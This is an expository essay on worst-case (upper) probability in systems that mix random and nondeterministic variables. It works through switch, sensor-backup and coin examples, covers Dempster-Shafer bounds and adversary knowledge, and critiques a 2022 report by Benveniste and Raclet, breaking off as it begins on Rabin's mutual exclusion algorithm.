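# Risk as a worst-case probability when some variables have no distribution

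## Variables with a distribution and variables without one

When some variables in a system follow a known probability distribution and others have no distribution, the worst-case probability of an event is the highest probability it can reach over all the ways of choosing values for the variables without a distribution. Engineers who verify software and hardware use it to bound the chance of a failure, and Benveniste and Raclet (2022) define "risk" as this probability in *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Automata*. Statisticians and philosophers call it upper probability.

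Such mixed systems are common. Piribauer (2024), in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, attributes the random behaviour of software and hardware to randomised algorithms and to components with known failure probabilities. The remaining uncertainty, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, comes from unknown operating environments, users, and concurrent processes. A variable subject to nondeterminism is an unresolved variable, meaning that it has a known list of possible values but no probability distribution over them.

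### A part and a switch

Suppose a machine contains a part and a two-position switch. The part fails on a given day with probability 0.1 if the switch is up and 0.3 if it is down. Nobody knows anything about the switch's position. What is the probability that the part fails?

Probability theory starts from a set of outcomes, the ways things could turn out. An event is a collection of outcomes. A probability function gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole set. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. The outcomes, the events and the function together make a probability space.

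The switch and the part have four joint outcomes: up and fails, up and works, down and fails, down and works. The event "failure" contains two of them. The probability of "up and fails" is 0.1 times the probability that the switch is up, which the description of the machine doesn't give. So the description gives two smaller probability spaces, one for each position of the switch, rather than a single space covering all four outcomes.

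*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, a paper on what the participants in a system can learn about each other, describes this situation in general terms. If a system begins with a nondeterministic move, it has a separate distribution over its possible histories for each opening move, and no single distribution over all of them. In one of the paper's examples, Bob feeds an input to a program, and a cosmic ray disturbs the run with a small probability ε. That probability is the same whichever input Bob picks, so it can be stated without knowing how he chooses. The probability that the part fails is harder to state because it depends on the switch.

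A resolution is a rule that settles every unresolved variable. "Up" is one resolution of the switch and "down" is another. A resolution may also use chance, for instance by tossing a biased coin and putting the switch up with probability q. The probability of failure is then

0.1q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 − 0.2q.

As q goes from 0 to 1, this takes every value from 0.3 down to 0.1. Failure has an ordinary probability only under a given resolution. Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, a tutorial on software that computes such figures, gives the general rule that one can define probabilities only for a specific strategy, which is her word for a resolution. The part therefore has a range of failure probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.3, rather than a single one, and the pessimistic definition uses the highest, 0.3.

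Papers differ on whether a variable without a distribution may be set by flipping a coin. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) allows it, while *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) counts it as extra power that many earlier models had to grant. Allowing the coin doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of an event. If the probability is 0.1 under one choice and 0.3 under the other, any weighted average lies between them. The coin can change the extremes of other quantities. Piribauer notes that the largest possible variance may require a randomised choice.

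### The definition

Write r for a resolution and P_r(A) for the probability of event A once r has settled everything. Then

worst-case P(A) = supremum over allowed resolutions r of P_r(A),

best-case P(A) = infimum over allowed resolutions r of P_r(A).

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2006) gives the example of the set 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, which has supremum 1 although no member equals 1. With two switch positions, the supremum is just the larger of two numbers, but the concept becomes useful once choices repeat.

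*Probabilistic Model Checking*, an Oxford lecture course (Parker, 2011), gives an example in which a process can repeatedly choose between two actions. The first tosses a fair coin and stops at heads or tails. The second goes straight to tails with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the choice. A rule that tosses the coin at once reaches tails with probability 0.5. A rule that first tries the second action once reaches tails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and two tries give 0.755. After n tries the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 1 but stays below it for every finite n. The worst-case probability of tails is 1, which a rule that always chooses the second action attains. The best case is 0.5.

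Step-by-step models of this kind are Markov decision processes. At each step, an unresolved choice determines the distribution from which the next state is drawn. A resolution has to cover every situation that might come up, so Parker defines it as a function from each possible history so far to the next choice.

Partial knowledge removes some of the allowed resolutions, which can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged. For example, if a maintenance log shows that the switch is up at least half the time, that rules out every q below 0.5, and the range for the probability of failure shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.2. Philosophers call the set of remaining distributions a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

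The best case needs no separate calculation. Halpern states the identity that links it to the worst case and leaves the proof to the reader, but the proof is short. Under any single resolution the ordinary rule for opposites holds:

P_r(A) = 1 − P_r(not A).

Now take the infimum over r on both sides. The right-hand side is smallest when P_r(not A) is largest, so

best-case P(A) = 1 − worst-case P(not A).

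In the switch example, A is failure. The part works with probability 0.9 if the switch is up and 0.7 if it is down, so the worst-case probability of "works" is 0.9, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 is the lowest probability of failure. "Worst case" is an awkward term for a 0.9 chance of working, because it suits events that somebody wants to avoid. For any other event, it just means the highest probability.

Worst-case probabilities are also not true probabilities, because the figures for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 1. The worst-case figures for "fails" and "works" are 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 1.2. One figure is calculated with the switch down and the other with it up, and no machine is in both states at once. The best-case figures, 0.1 and 0.7, add up to only 0.8 for the same reason. Adding the worst-case probabilities of separate failures gives an upper bound on the chance that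 at least one occurs, though the bound may be loose.

The figure does support a guarantee. In Kwiatkowska's account, a model satisfies the requirement "the probability of failure is at most p" only if the requirement holds under every strategy, so checking it means comparing p with the worst-case probability. The part meets the requirement when p is 0.3 but fails it when p is 0.25, even if the switch has been up all year.

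### Where 0.2 would come from

Choosing the midpoint of the range, 0.2, as a compromise adds a distribution, because the formula 0.3 − 0.2q equals 0.2 only when q is one half, which makes up and down equally likely. People usually justify this by the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another.

Halpern objects that the assumption carries more information than it seems to. His example is a coin of unknown bias. If we assume that heads and tails are equally likely and that successive tosses are independent, then a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. Someone who has no idea of the bias should not be that confident. The same problem arises with the switch. If 1,000 such machines have their switches set independently at 50:50, the number of failures in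 a day will be between 160 and 240 with probability above 0.99. But if one installer left all the switches down, about 300 parts would fail.

The 50:50 assumption also depends on how the switch's positions are counted. If the switch turns out to have two down positions that do the same thing, assigning equal probability to the three positions gives a failure probability of about 0.23, while the range remains 0.1 to 0.3.

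Compare a different part, one that fails with probability 0.2 in either position. Its worst case and best case are both 0.2. Nobody can tell whether it will fail tomorrow, but there is nothing missing from the description of its chances. Halpern treats the gap between the upper and lower figures as a measure of ignorance about the event, and by that measure the second part scores 0 and the first part 0.2. Reporting 0.2 for both would erase the difference. (Whether someone who has to act should average anyway is a question about rules of choice, and Ellsberg's urn is the classic test of it.)

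In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases is known, and used "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Risk defined as a worst-case probability covers both. In his terms, the 0.1 and the 0.3 are risks, and the position of the switch is an uncertainty.

### Reasons for leaving a variable open

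Parker tells his students that some aspects of a system "should not be modelled probabilistically", and he lists four sources of them: parallel components, unknown environments, unknown parameters and deliberate abstraction. These sources differ in what could later supply the missing distribution.

Sometimes there are no data. Nobody has recorded the position of the switch, just as nobody has tossed Halpern's coin. A distribution may well exist in such cases, and a few months of records would narrow the range of possible probabilities or replace it with a single value.

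Past records are much less helpful when somebody else makes the choice. An operator who has kept the switch up for a year can put it down tomorrow, perhaps because of something the machine did. In software, the choice is often made by a scheduler, the part of a computer system that decides which of several running processes acts next. The order may depend on the load, the hardware and the other programs present, so a proof that assumed a distribution over orders would apply to one installation at most. Security protocols are the clearest case. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* cites the requirement that an adversary have only a negligible chance of guessing a secret message under every order the scheduler might choose, not just a typical one.

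A third reason is that the design is unfinished. The engineers may not yet have decided whether the machine will ship with the switch up or down, and a frequency would be meaningless because there are no machines to count. Parker's example is a communication protocol designed for message delays between a stated minimum and maximum. The protocol has to work at every delay in that interval, and a worst-case figure computed over the interval remains valid whichever delay the finished network has.

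Finally, a modeller may deliberately discard a distribution. Suppose an engineer knows how likely each of forty operating temperatures is and how often a part fails at each. To keep the model small, she groups the temperatures into "cool" and "hot" and assigns no distribution to the exact temperature within each group. The worst case then uses the highest failure probability in each group. The bound is still safe, but it may be well above the figure the detailed model would have given. Restoring some of the detail would fix this. I think this is the only case where a high worst-case probability may result mostly from the model's simplifications rather than the machine itself.

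### The adversary

We can imagine an adversary who sets the variables that have no distribution to make failure as likely as possible. Computer scientists also call this adversary a demon, or a scheduler even when the problem involves no scheduling.

The adversary controls only the unresolved variables. It can put the switch down, but the part still works seven times in ten when it does. *Randomized protocols for asynchronous consensus*, which covers protocols that use coin flips to help separate processes reach agreement, gives the order of the calculation. It first fixes an adversary, so that only the coin flips determine what happens, then averages over the coin flips, and finally looks for the adversary that gives the worst average. Taking the worst case over everything at once, including the coin flips, would show only that the part can fail, which an engineer would already know.

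The part fails with probability at most 0.3 even if no such adversary exists. A careful technician may control the switch, or vibration may move it now and then. The bound still holds because the adversary is a device for finding the largest number in a set, and the set is the same whatever moves the switch. The bound is not a forecast, because it gives no information about how often the switch is down. A long run of machines might show failures on 12 per cent of days without contradicting it.

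Who controls the variable determines which end of the range matters. If the engineer sets the switch herself, she will put it up, and her figure is 0.1. Computer scientists call this kind of friendly choice angelic, and *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* treats choice that way throughout, as something under the programmer's control. According to the paper, most earlier work took the demonic view, in which the programmer must show that the program is correct whatever an outside agent does.

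## A missed alarm in a sensor with a backup

The switch example involved a single choice between two positions. Benveniste and Raclet introduce their definition of risk with a harder case, a sensor that runs in steps, breaks at random, and may or may not receive a backup. Random events now alternate with choices that have no distribution, and a breakdown at one step carries over to the next.

### The model

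Suppose the sensor measures the pressure in a tank. At step n the true pressure is xₙ and the sensor's reading is yₙ. The true pressure depends on its previous value and on an input uₙ, which the engineers can observe. While the sensor works, the reading equals the true pressure. During a failure, noise vₙ corrupts it:

yₙ = ψ(xₙ, vₙ) if fₙ is true, and yₙ = xₙ otherwise.

Here fₙ is true when the sensor is in a failed state at step n, and ψ is an unspecified function. The noise has a known distribution and is independent from one step to the next.

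A failure starts with a "root failure" rfₙ, which has probability 10⁻⁶ at each step, and lasts until a backup sensor arrives. The variable bkₙ is true when there is a backup at step n:

fₙ = (rfₙ or fₙ₋₁) and not bkₙ.

The sensor starts healthy. Because of the "and not", a backup at step n makes the sensor healthy at that step, whatever happened before. The model gives bkₙ no distribution, so it is the unresolved variable.

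An alarm should sound when the pressure xₙ exceeds a threshold y_max, but it responds to the reading yₙ. It therefore fails to sound if xₙ > y_max and yₙ ≤ y_max. Benveniste and Raclet ask for the risk of this event, by which they mean a pessimistic evaluation of its probability, "with nondeterminism acting as an adversary".

### One step

The example has no numbers for the noise, so a calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that the pressure is above the threshold, and that noise which reaches the reading has a 0.2 chance of pulling it down to the threshold or below. (If the pressure is not above the threshold, there is no alarm to miss and the risk is 0.) For a sensor that was healthy at the previous step, chance can turn out in four ways:

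| Root failure | Noise would hide the alarm | Probability | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.0000002 | alarm missed | alarm raised |
| yes | no | 0.0000008 | alarm raised | alarm raised |
| no | yes | 0.1999998 | alarm raised | alarm raised |
| no | no | 0.7999992 | alarm raised | alarm raised |

A missed alarm occurs only in the first row, and only without a backup. In the worst case, the adversary withholds the backup, so the probability of a missed alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the best case, the backup is present and the probability is 0.

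If the sensor had already failed at the previous step, the reading can be corrupted without a root failure. The worst-case probability of a missed alarm is then 0.2, the chance that the noise hides it.

Benveniste and Raclet reach the same result for the failed sensor, but in their 2022 report they mistakenly treat a sensor that failed at the previous step as still failed whether or not a backup arrives. By their own equation, when fₙ₋₁ is true, fₙ is true only if bkₙ is false. Correcting the mistake leaves the worst-case probability at 0.2, because the adversary withholds the backup anyway, but lowers the best-case probability from 0.2 to 0, which is its value when a backup arrives.

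Benveniste and Raclet assemble the model from separate components. The first describes only the pressure and the reading, and in it fₙ is an unresolved variable. With only that component and the noise, the adversary could declare the sensor failed at every step, and the risk would be 0.2 throughout. Adding the component with the distribution for root failures reduces the risk for a healthy sensor by a factor of a million.

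### An hour without a backup

Suppose that a step lasts one second and no backup ever arrives. At step 3,600 the sensor is in a failed state if at least one root failure has occurred by then, which has probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0036.

Multiplying by 0.2 gives a probability of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a missed alarm at that step. No other resolution gives a higher probability, because a backup can end a failure but can't start one. The probability is 0 if a backup is always present, or even if one is present only at step 3,600.

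The whole range from 0 to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ comes from one unresolved variable, so a maintenance rule that restricts this variable would narrow the range. For example, if the operators guarantee a backup within 60 steps of any failure, only root failures in the last 60 steps can matter, and the worst case falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

These figures are for one particular step. The probability of at least one missed alarm during the hour, with the pressure high throughout and no backup, is about 0.0036. That is five times the figure for step 3,600, because a failed sensor that misses one alarm in five will almost certainly miss one before long. But most of these silences would be short. The noise is independent at each step, so the probability that a failed sensor stays silent for ten given steps in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An engineer who quotes a risk for this sensor therefore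 has to say whether a "missed alarm" means one second of silence or ten seconds in a row.

### Mixed systems

Benveniste and Raclet put examples like this into a general form called a mixed system. It has four parts:

- a set Ω of random outcomes;
- an ordinary probability π on those outcomes;
- a set X of variables, whose joint values are the system's states;
- a relation C, which lists the states compatible with each outcome.

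For one step of the sensor, an outcome consists of a noise value and whether root failure occurs. A state assigns values to the pressure, reading, input, noise, failure and backup. The model's equations form the relation C. Once the previous pressure, the previous failure state and the current input are fixed, each outcome is compatible with two states, one with a backup and one without.

A mixed system first draws an outcome ω at random according to π. Then something outside the model picks one of the states compatible with ω. Some outcomes may have no compatible state, for instance because an observation has ruled them out. Benveniste and Raclet discard such outcomes and rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to 1, which matters a great deal in the three prisoners problem. In the sensor example so far, every outcome has a compatible state.

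The outer probability of an event A is then

outer P(A) = probability of drawing an outcome compatible with at least one state in A.

The risk of a missed alarm is the total probability of the table rows where "alarm missed" appears in either of the last two columns. There is one such row, so the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

At one extreme, a system with only one random outcome is purely nondeterministic, and each event has outer probability 1 if it is possible and 0 if it is not. At the other, every outcome has exactly one compatible state, and the outer probability is an ordinary probability.

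Benveniste and Raclet limit the definition to finite or countable sets of outcomes. With continuous noise, any exact reading has probability 0, so once the reading is observed, their test for whether a model contradicts itself would reject a sensible model of a failed sensor.

### Why the outer probability is a worst case

For finite systems, a short argument shows that the outer probability equals the worst-case probability, even though it is defined by counting outcomes, without an adversary or a supremum.

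Leave out the outcomes with no compatible state, and write p(ω) for the rescaled probability of each remaining outcome. A resolution r is a rule that looks at ω and picks a compatible state, possibly with the help of a coin. Write r(A | ω) for the chance that it picks a state in A. The event then has the ordinary probability

P_r(A) = sum over ω of p(ω) × r(A | ω).

r(A | ω) is 0 if no state in A is compatible with ω, and at most 1 otherwise. So P_r(A) can't exceed the total probability of the outcomes that have a compatible state in A, which is the outer probability. A resolution that picks a compatible state in A whenever there is one reaches that total, so the supremum over resolutions is a maximum and equals the outer probability.

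The construction comes from statistics. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967), reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), starts from a mapping that sends each random outcome to a set of possible states rather than to a single state. The relation C also maps each outcome to a set of states. The probability of an outcome can go to any one compatible state or be divided among several. Each way of assigning the probabilities produces an ordinary distribution over the states. The upper probability of an event is its maximum probability over all these distributions, and the lower probability is the minimum.

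Dempster also proved a converse for finite sets of states. Any distribution that stays between the lower and upper probabilities for every event comes from some way of sharing out the pieces, so these bounds determine the whole set of distributions. Every corner of the set can be obtained by ranking the states in some order and giving the whole probability of each outcome to the highest-ranked state compatible with it. Every other member is a mixture of the corners. With m states there are m! rankings, and so at most m! corners.

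The failed sensor can serve as an example. Ignore everything except the backup and the alarm, and three states remain: missed without a backup, raised without a backup, and raised with a backup. There are six rankings, but some give the same distribution, so the set has four corners:

| Missed, no backup | Raised, no backup | Raised, backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
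| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The backup never arrives in the first row and always arrives in the last. In the second row, it arrives exactly when the noise would have done no harm. Only someone who sees the noise before deciding whether the backup arrives could arrange this.

Seeing the noise doesn't help the adversary cause a missed alarm, since the first row already reaches 0.2, but it can help with other events. One example is a "wrong" backup decision, meaning that the backup is missing when the noise would hide the alarm, or present when the noise would be harmless. An adversary who sees the noise can make the decision wrong every time. One who has to decide beforehand can make it wrong with probability at most 0.8, by always supplying the backup. The outer probability of a wrong decision is 1, which is the worst case for an adversary who sees everything. It can overstate the danger from one who sees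 less, and this is the central issue in Rabin's mutual exclusion algorithm.

The same issue comes up when somebody translates the machine with the switch into a mixed system. In that machine the position came before the random outcome, but a mixed system draws the random outcome first. If the modeller draws two independent results for the part, one for each position of the switch, the adversary sees both and chooses a position in which the part fails whenever one exists. The outer probability of failure is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 instead of the correct 0.3. A single draw with three outcomes gives 0.3: the part fails in either position (probability 0.1), fails only with the switch down (0.2), or works in either position (0.7). Both translations give the right failure rate for each fixed position, so testing the part with the switch up and then with it down would not reveal the difference.

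### The best case

We find the lowest probability of A by reversing the rule and picking a state outside A whenever the outcome allows one. A then happens only for outcomes whose compatible states all lie in A. The probability of drawing such an outcome is Dempster's lower probability, which equals the best-case probability. *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (2018) says that Glenn Shafer coined the term "belief function" when he proposed using these lower probabilities to represent evidence. An outcome counts as evidence for A if it leaves no possibility outside A.

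This definition requires that outcomes with no compatible state be discarded first. Such an outcome would count toward the lower probability of every event, because it has no compatible state outside the event, and the lower probability could then exceed the upper one. *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, which replaces Dempster's mapping with a relation, imposes a corresponding restriction for the same reason.

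The second slip in Benveniste and Raclet's 2022 report concerns this figure. Their printed formula for the inner probability counts the outcomes compatible with every state in A. The usual lower probability counts the outcomes whose compatible states all lie in A. The two conditions sound alike but run in opposite directions. For the failed sensor with its three states, they give the following results:

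| Event | Worst case | Best case | Printed inner formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm missed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| alarm raised without a backup | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| backup present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| alarm raised | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| any of the three states | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The printed formula's error is clearest in the first and last rows. A backup can prevent the missed alarm, so its lowest probability is 0, but the formula gives 0.2. The last row should be 1 because one of the three states must occur, but the formula gives 0 because no outcome is compatible with all three. The formula does even worse in the full model, where each state also includes a noise value. No outcome is compatible with two states with different noise values, so the formula gives 0 for every event that includes such a pair, however likely the event is.

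Benveniste and Raclet describe their inner probability as super-additive, meaning that if events A and B can't both happen, the value for "A or B" is at least the sum of the values for A and B. The usual lower probability has this property, since an outcome whose states all lie in A, or all lie in B, has all its states in "A or B". The printed formula doesn't have it. In the last column, "alarm raised without a backup" has 0.8 and "backup present" has 1, but "alarm raised", which combines them, has only 0.8. Enlarging an event can't raise the formula's value, because it makes the formula's condition harder to satisfy.

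The report also notes that the outer and inner probabilities agree for an event containing a single state, which is true of the printed formula. If this held for the usual lower probability in a finite system, every outcome with positive probability would leave exactly one state possible.

The formula does, however, compute a known quantity, which appears in Dempster's paper and which Shafer named the commonality function. Dempster introduced it for combining independent sources of information about the same states. A set of states is compatible with two sources together if it is compatible with each of them, so the two probabilities multiply when the sources are independent. Upper and lower probabilities have no such simple product rule. Benveniste and Raclet combine two mixed systems in the same way, by drawing the outcomes independently and keeping the states compatible with both. For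 systems with the same variables, the printed formula would therefore be convenient to compute, apart from the final rescaling, but it isn't a best-case probability. The sensor's risk figures don't depend on it, because they use only the outer probability.

### Adding up risks

Outer probabilities are sub-additive, meaning that the worst-case probability of "A or B" is at most the sum of the worst-case probabilities of A and B. This holds because any outcome compatible with "A or B" must be compatible with A or with B. For the failed sensor, "alarm missed" and "alarm raised without a backup" have worst-case probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Together they form the event "no backup", whose worst-case probability is 1. The sum is exact here because withholding the backup is the worst resolution for both events.

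A sum of worst-case probabilities can be a loose bound even when the same resolution is the worst for every event. In the hour of high pressure, the worst-case probabilities of a missed alarm at each of the 3,600 steps add up to about 1.3, which is useless as a bound because it is above 1. The true worst-case probability of at least one missed alarm is about 0.0036. The sum is much larger because one root failure early in the hour can cause hundreds of missed alarms, and the sum counts that failure at each of them.

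Sub-additivity doesn't justify multiplying the healthy sensor's figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ by 3,600 to bound the risk over the hour, because that figure applies only to a step that begins with a healthy sensor. The product, 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, is only a fifth of the true risk.

### Why the figure can't be read off from records

Benveniste and Raclet point out that outer probabilities do not support the usual limit theorems of statistics, such as the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. The law of large numbers lets us estimate a probability from data. If a part fails with probability 0.2 each day, independently of other days, the share of days with a failure settles near 0.2.

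Suppose somebody leaves the switch up for the first 10 days, then down until day 100, then up until day 1,000, and so on, with each stretch ending at ten times the day count of the last. The expected share of days with a failure never settles. It is 0.1 after 10 days, 0.28 after 100, about 0.12 after 1,000 and about 0.28 after 10,000. But if each day's position is set before that day's random outcome, the long-run share must still stay between 0.1 and 0.3.

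The limit theorems assume that the underlying probabilities stay the same over time, and a nondeterministic choice between two statistical models violates that assumption. Benveniste and Raclet describe a remedy, which is to keep the two models separate. An engineer would sort the records into days with the switch up and days with it down, and the law of large numbers would hold within each group. They add that this soon becomes cumbersome when a model contains several such choices. A mixed system keeps the random part in an ordinary probability space, where standard statistics still applies. Engineers could therefore estimate the sensor's root failure rate from records, but they couldn't estimate the worst-case probability of a missed alarm directly from the missed alarms.

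### When the noise and the failure may be connected

The calculation for the healthy sensor multiplied 10⁻⁶ by 0.2, which assumes that root failures and noise are independent. Benveniste and Raclet's convention is to treat the random variables of separate components as independent when the components are combined. This makes it easy to build large models from parts, but the assumption could be false for this sensor. A drop in the supply voltage might cause the root failure and lower the reading at the same time.

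Suppose the engineers know the two probabilities but not how the events are related. The probability that both occur can't exceed the probability of either one, so it is at most 10⁻⁶, a limit called a Fréchet bound. It reaches the bound if the noise would hide the alarm at every root failure, and at enough other times to bring its total probability to 0.2. Leaving the dependence open therefore raises the healthy sensor's one-step risk from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The figure at step 3,600 also rises fivefold, from about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.0036, if the noise may also depend on earlier failures. For a sensor already known to have failed, the risk rises from 0.2 to 1, because failures are so rare that the noise could hide the alarm during all of them and still have an overall probability of 0.2.

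The risk the engineers can justify depends on how they obtained the 0.2. If they tested failed sensors and found that the noise hid one alarm in five, the product is correct without any assumption of independence, because the probability that two events both occur is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If they measured the noise on healthy sensors in a laboratory, they can justify only the higher figure. Testing failed sensors could reduce the stated risk by up to a factor of five with no change to the sensor.

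Dempster was cautious about independence from the start. He wrote that its real-world meaning is harder to describe than its mathematical definition, and that for measurements the question is whether the errors are independent. Forty years later, in a foreword to Yager and Liu's collection, he and Shafer reported that people were still asking how to tell whether bodies of evidence are independent, and what to do when they aren't.

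A mixed system can't represent this kind of ignorance exactly. In any mixed system, two events A and B satisfy

best-case P(A) + best-case P(B) ≤ best-case P(A or B) + best-case P(A and B).

In a mixed system, the lowest probabilities of A and B add up to at most the sum of the lowest probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B", because an outcome that guarantees A or guarantees B also guarantees "A or B", and one that guarantees both is counted again under "A and B". Suppose A is a root failure, with a probability of exactly 0.000001, and B is noise that would hide the alarm, with a probability of exactly 0.2. These add up to 0.200001. The lowest probability of "A or B" is 0.2, when every root failure coincides with such noise, and the lowest probability of "A and B" is 0, when they never coincide. The sum of these two minimums is only 0.2, so the inequality fails. The set of distributions consistent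 with the two known probabilities still has a worst case and a best case for every event, but no single mixed system produces it.

An engineer who wants to keep using mixed systems can still get the right worst case for the missed alarm by deleting the noise's distribution and treating the noise as unresolved. The adversary then hides the alarm at every failure, and the one-step risk for a healthy sensor is again 10⁻⁶. However, the new model leaves out the measured probability of 0.2 that the noise would hide an alarm, and allows that probability to be anything from 0 to 1.

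## Rabin's mutual exclusion algorithm and what the adversary may see

In the sensor example, the worst-case probability of a wrong backup decision was 1 for an adversary who could see the noise first and 0.8 for one who couldn't. A worst-case probability is therefore undefined until we specify what the adversary knows when it chooses. Michael Rabin's 1982 algorithm for sharing a resource among computer processes shows how easy it is to get this wrong, though the same problem arises even with a single coin.

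### A coin and a guess

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* compares two short programs. One tosses a fair coin x and then lets an adversary set y to heads or tails. The other lets the adversary set y before the toss. If the adversary goes first, the probability that x = y is exactly 1/2 whatever it does, so the worst case is also 1/2. If the toss comes first, the adversary can copy the result, do the opposite, or mix the two, so it can reach any probability from 0 to 1, and the worst case is 1.

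The resolutions we allow depend on what the adversary knows. After the toss, there are four deterministic resolutions: always heads, always tails, copy x, and do the opposite of x. An adversary who can't see the coin can use only the first two, and both give a probability of 1/2. In general, an adversary who can't tell two histories apart has to treat them alike.

Rand and Zdancewic, in *Models for Probabilistic Programs with an Adversary*, use almost the same program and compare four adversaries:

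- one who knows the program but nothing about the run;
- one who knows the current value of every variable but not the history;
- one who knows the complete history;
- one who also knows the future, including coin tosses still to come.

The order of the toss and the choice matters only for the adversary who sees just the current values and the one who remembers past values. The adversary who knows only the program matches the coin with probability 1/2 in either order, and the one who knows the future always matches it. If the program overwrites x after the toss and before the choice, the adversary who remembers the toss can still be sure of matching it, but the one who sees only current values can't.

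An adversary who sees nothing can still make its choice depend on a coin toss if the program branches on the result. Suppose the program tosses a coin x and then runs one of two separate commands, one for heads and one for tails, each of which lets the adversary choose y. In Rand and Zdancewic's first model, the adversary fixes its choice for each command in advance. It can pick heads for the first and tails for the second, so x = y with certainty.

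The order of moves can also protect a program. One case study in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* simulates a fair coin using a coin whose bias an adversary keeps changing. John von Neumann's method tosses the coin twice, takes the first result if the two differ, and starts again if they agree. If heads has probability q on both tosses, then heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability q(1 − q), so the result is fair whatever q the adversary picked. But if the adversary could change the bias between the two tosses, it could set q to 0.9 and then to 0.1, and the simulated coin would land heads with probability 81/82.

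The same issue arises in network protocols when several computers need to produce a random bit together. Each computer could broadcast a random bit, and the output would be 1 if the number of ones is odd. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping* gives this as a method that fails, because messages within a round don't arrive simultaneously. A dishonest computer can wait for all the other bits, then send whichever bit produces the result it is meant to force.

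### Two coins

Suppose an adversary chooses which of two fair coins counts. If it chooses before the tosses, the probability of heads is 1/2. If it chooses after seeing both results, it can get heads unless both coins land tails, so the probability is 3/4. With n coins, this second probability would be 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Benveniste and Raclet treat these two procedures as interchangeable. An appendix to their 2022 report translates probabilistic automata, in which an unresolved choice selects a distribution and chance then draws the next state, into a model whose steps are mixed systems. A mixed system draws first and chooses afterwards. The translation therefore draws one state from every available distribution, independently, and lets the adversary pick among the results. "Clearly, these two samplings produce identical outcomes", they write. The possible outcomes are indeed identical, because either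 coin can land either way. But the worst-case probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the best case falls from 1/2 to 1/4. (The states have to record which coin landed, because the automaton lists its distributions as a set, and two identical ones would count as one.)

The change also undermines part of the theorem that the appendix sets out to prove, that the translation preserves simulation. One automaton simulates another if it can match each of the other's steps, including the probabilities. An automaton with one fair coin simulates an automaton that offers a choice of two fair coins, provided that what happens next depends only on whether the chosen coin lands heads or tails. After the translation, the first coin lands heads and the second tails in a quarter of the draws, and the adversary can then choose either face. No outcome of the single coin allows that choice, so the simulation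 fails. Benveniste and Raclet's proof compares the definitions only for mixed systems in which no choice remains, where the problem can't arise.

A single draw that served both switch positions gave the right failure probability for the machine, but here no single draw gives the right probability for every event. Let A be "heads", and let B be "the first coin is tossed and shows heads, or the second coin is tossed and shows tails". If the adversary picks a coin before the toss, A and B each have probability 1/2 whichever coin it picks. The lowest probability of "A or B" is 1/2, when it picks the first coin, and the lowest probability of "A and B" is 0, when it picks the second. These add up to 1/2, while the lowest probabilities of A and B add up to 1. This breaks the inequality that every mixed system satisfies, as in the example of the sensor whose noise and failures may be connected, so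 no single mixed system can represent picking a coin and then tossing it.

A sequence of steps can represent a choice made before the draw. Benveniste and Raclet say that their automata resolve choices "first-and-last", because somebody selects an action before the draw and makes any remaining choices after it. If "take the first coin" and "take the second coin" are separate actions, each leads to a mixed system with one toss, and heads has probability 1/2 again.

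### Rabin's lottery

In the mutual exclusion problem, up to n processes compete for a resource, such as a printer, that only one of them can hold at a time. A process is in its "critical section" while it holds the resource. A scheduler decides which process takes the next step. The processes communicate through one shared variable, which a process can read and rewrite in a single uninterrupted step. A solution should let some process in whenever any are waiting, and it should not leave any process waiting forever (called "lockout").

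Without randomness, the shared variable has to be large. *N process synchronization by 4 log2 N valued shared variable* (1980), the conference version of Rabin's work, cites a proof that N processes need N/2 values to avoid lockout and N + 1 to limit how long any process waits. Rabin used a lottery instead, and his 1982 paper, *N process mutual exclusion with bounded waiting by 4 log2 N*, gives the size as 4 log₂ N values, or 80 for about a million processes. The version of the code that Saias later analysed needs about 5,000 values, still far below a million, because the variable also stores the round's number, which has 100 possible values.

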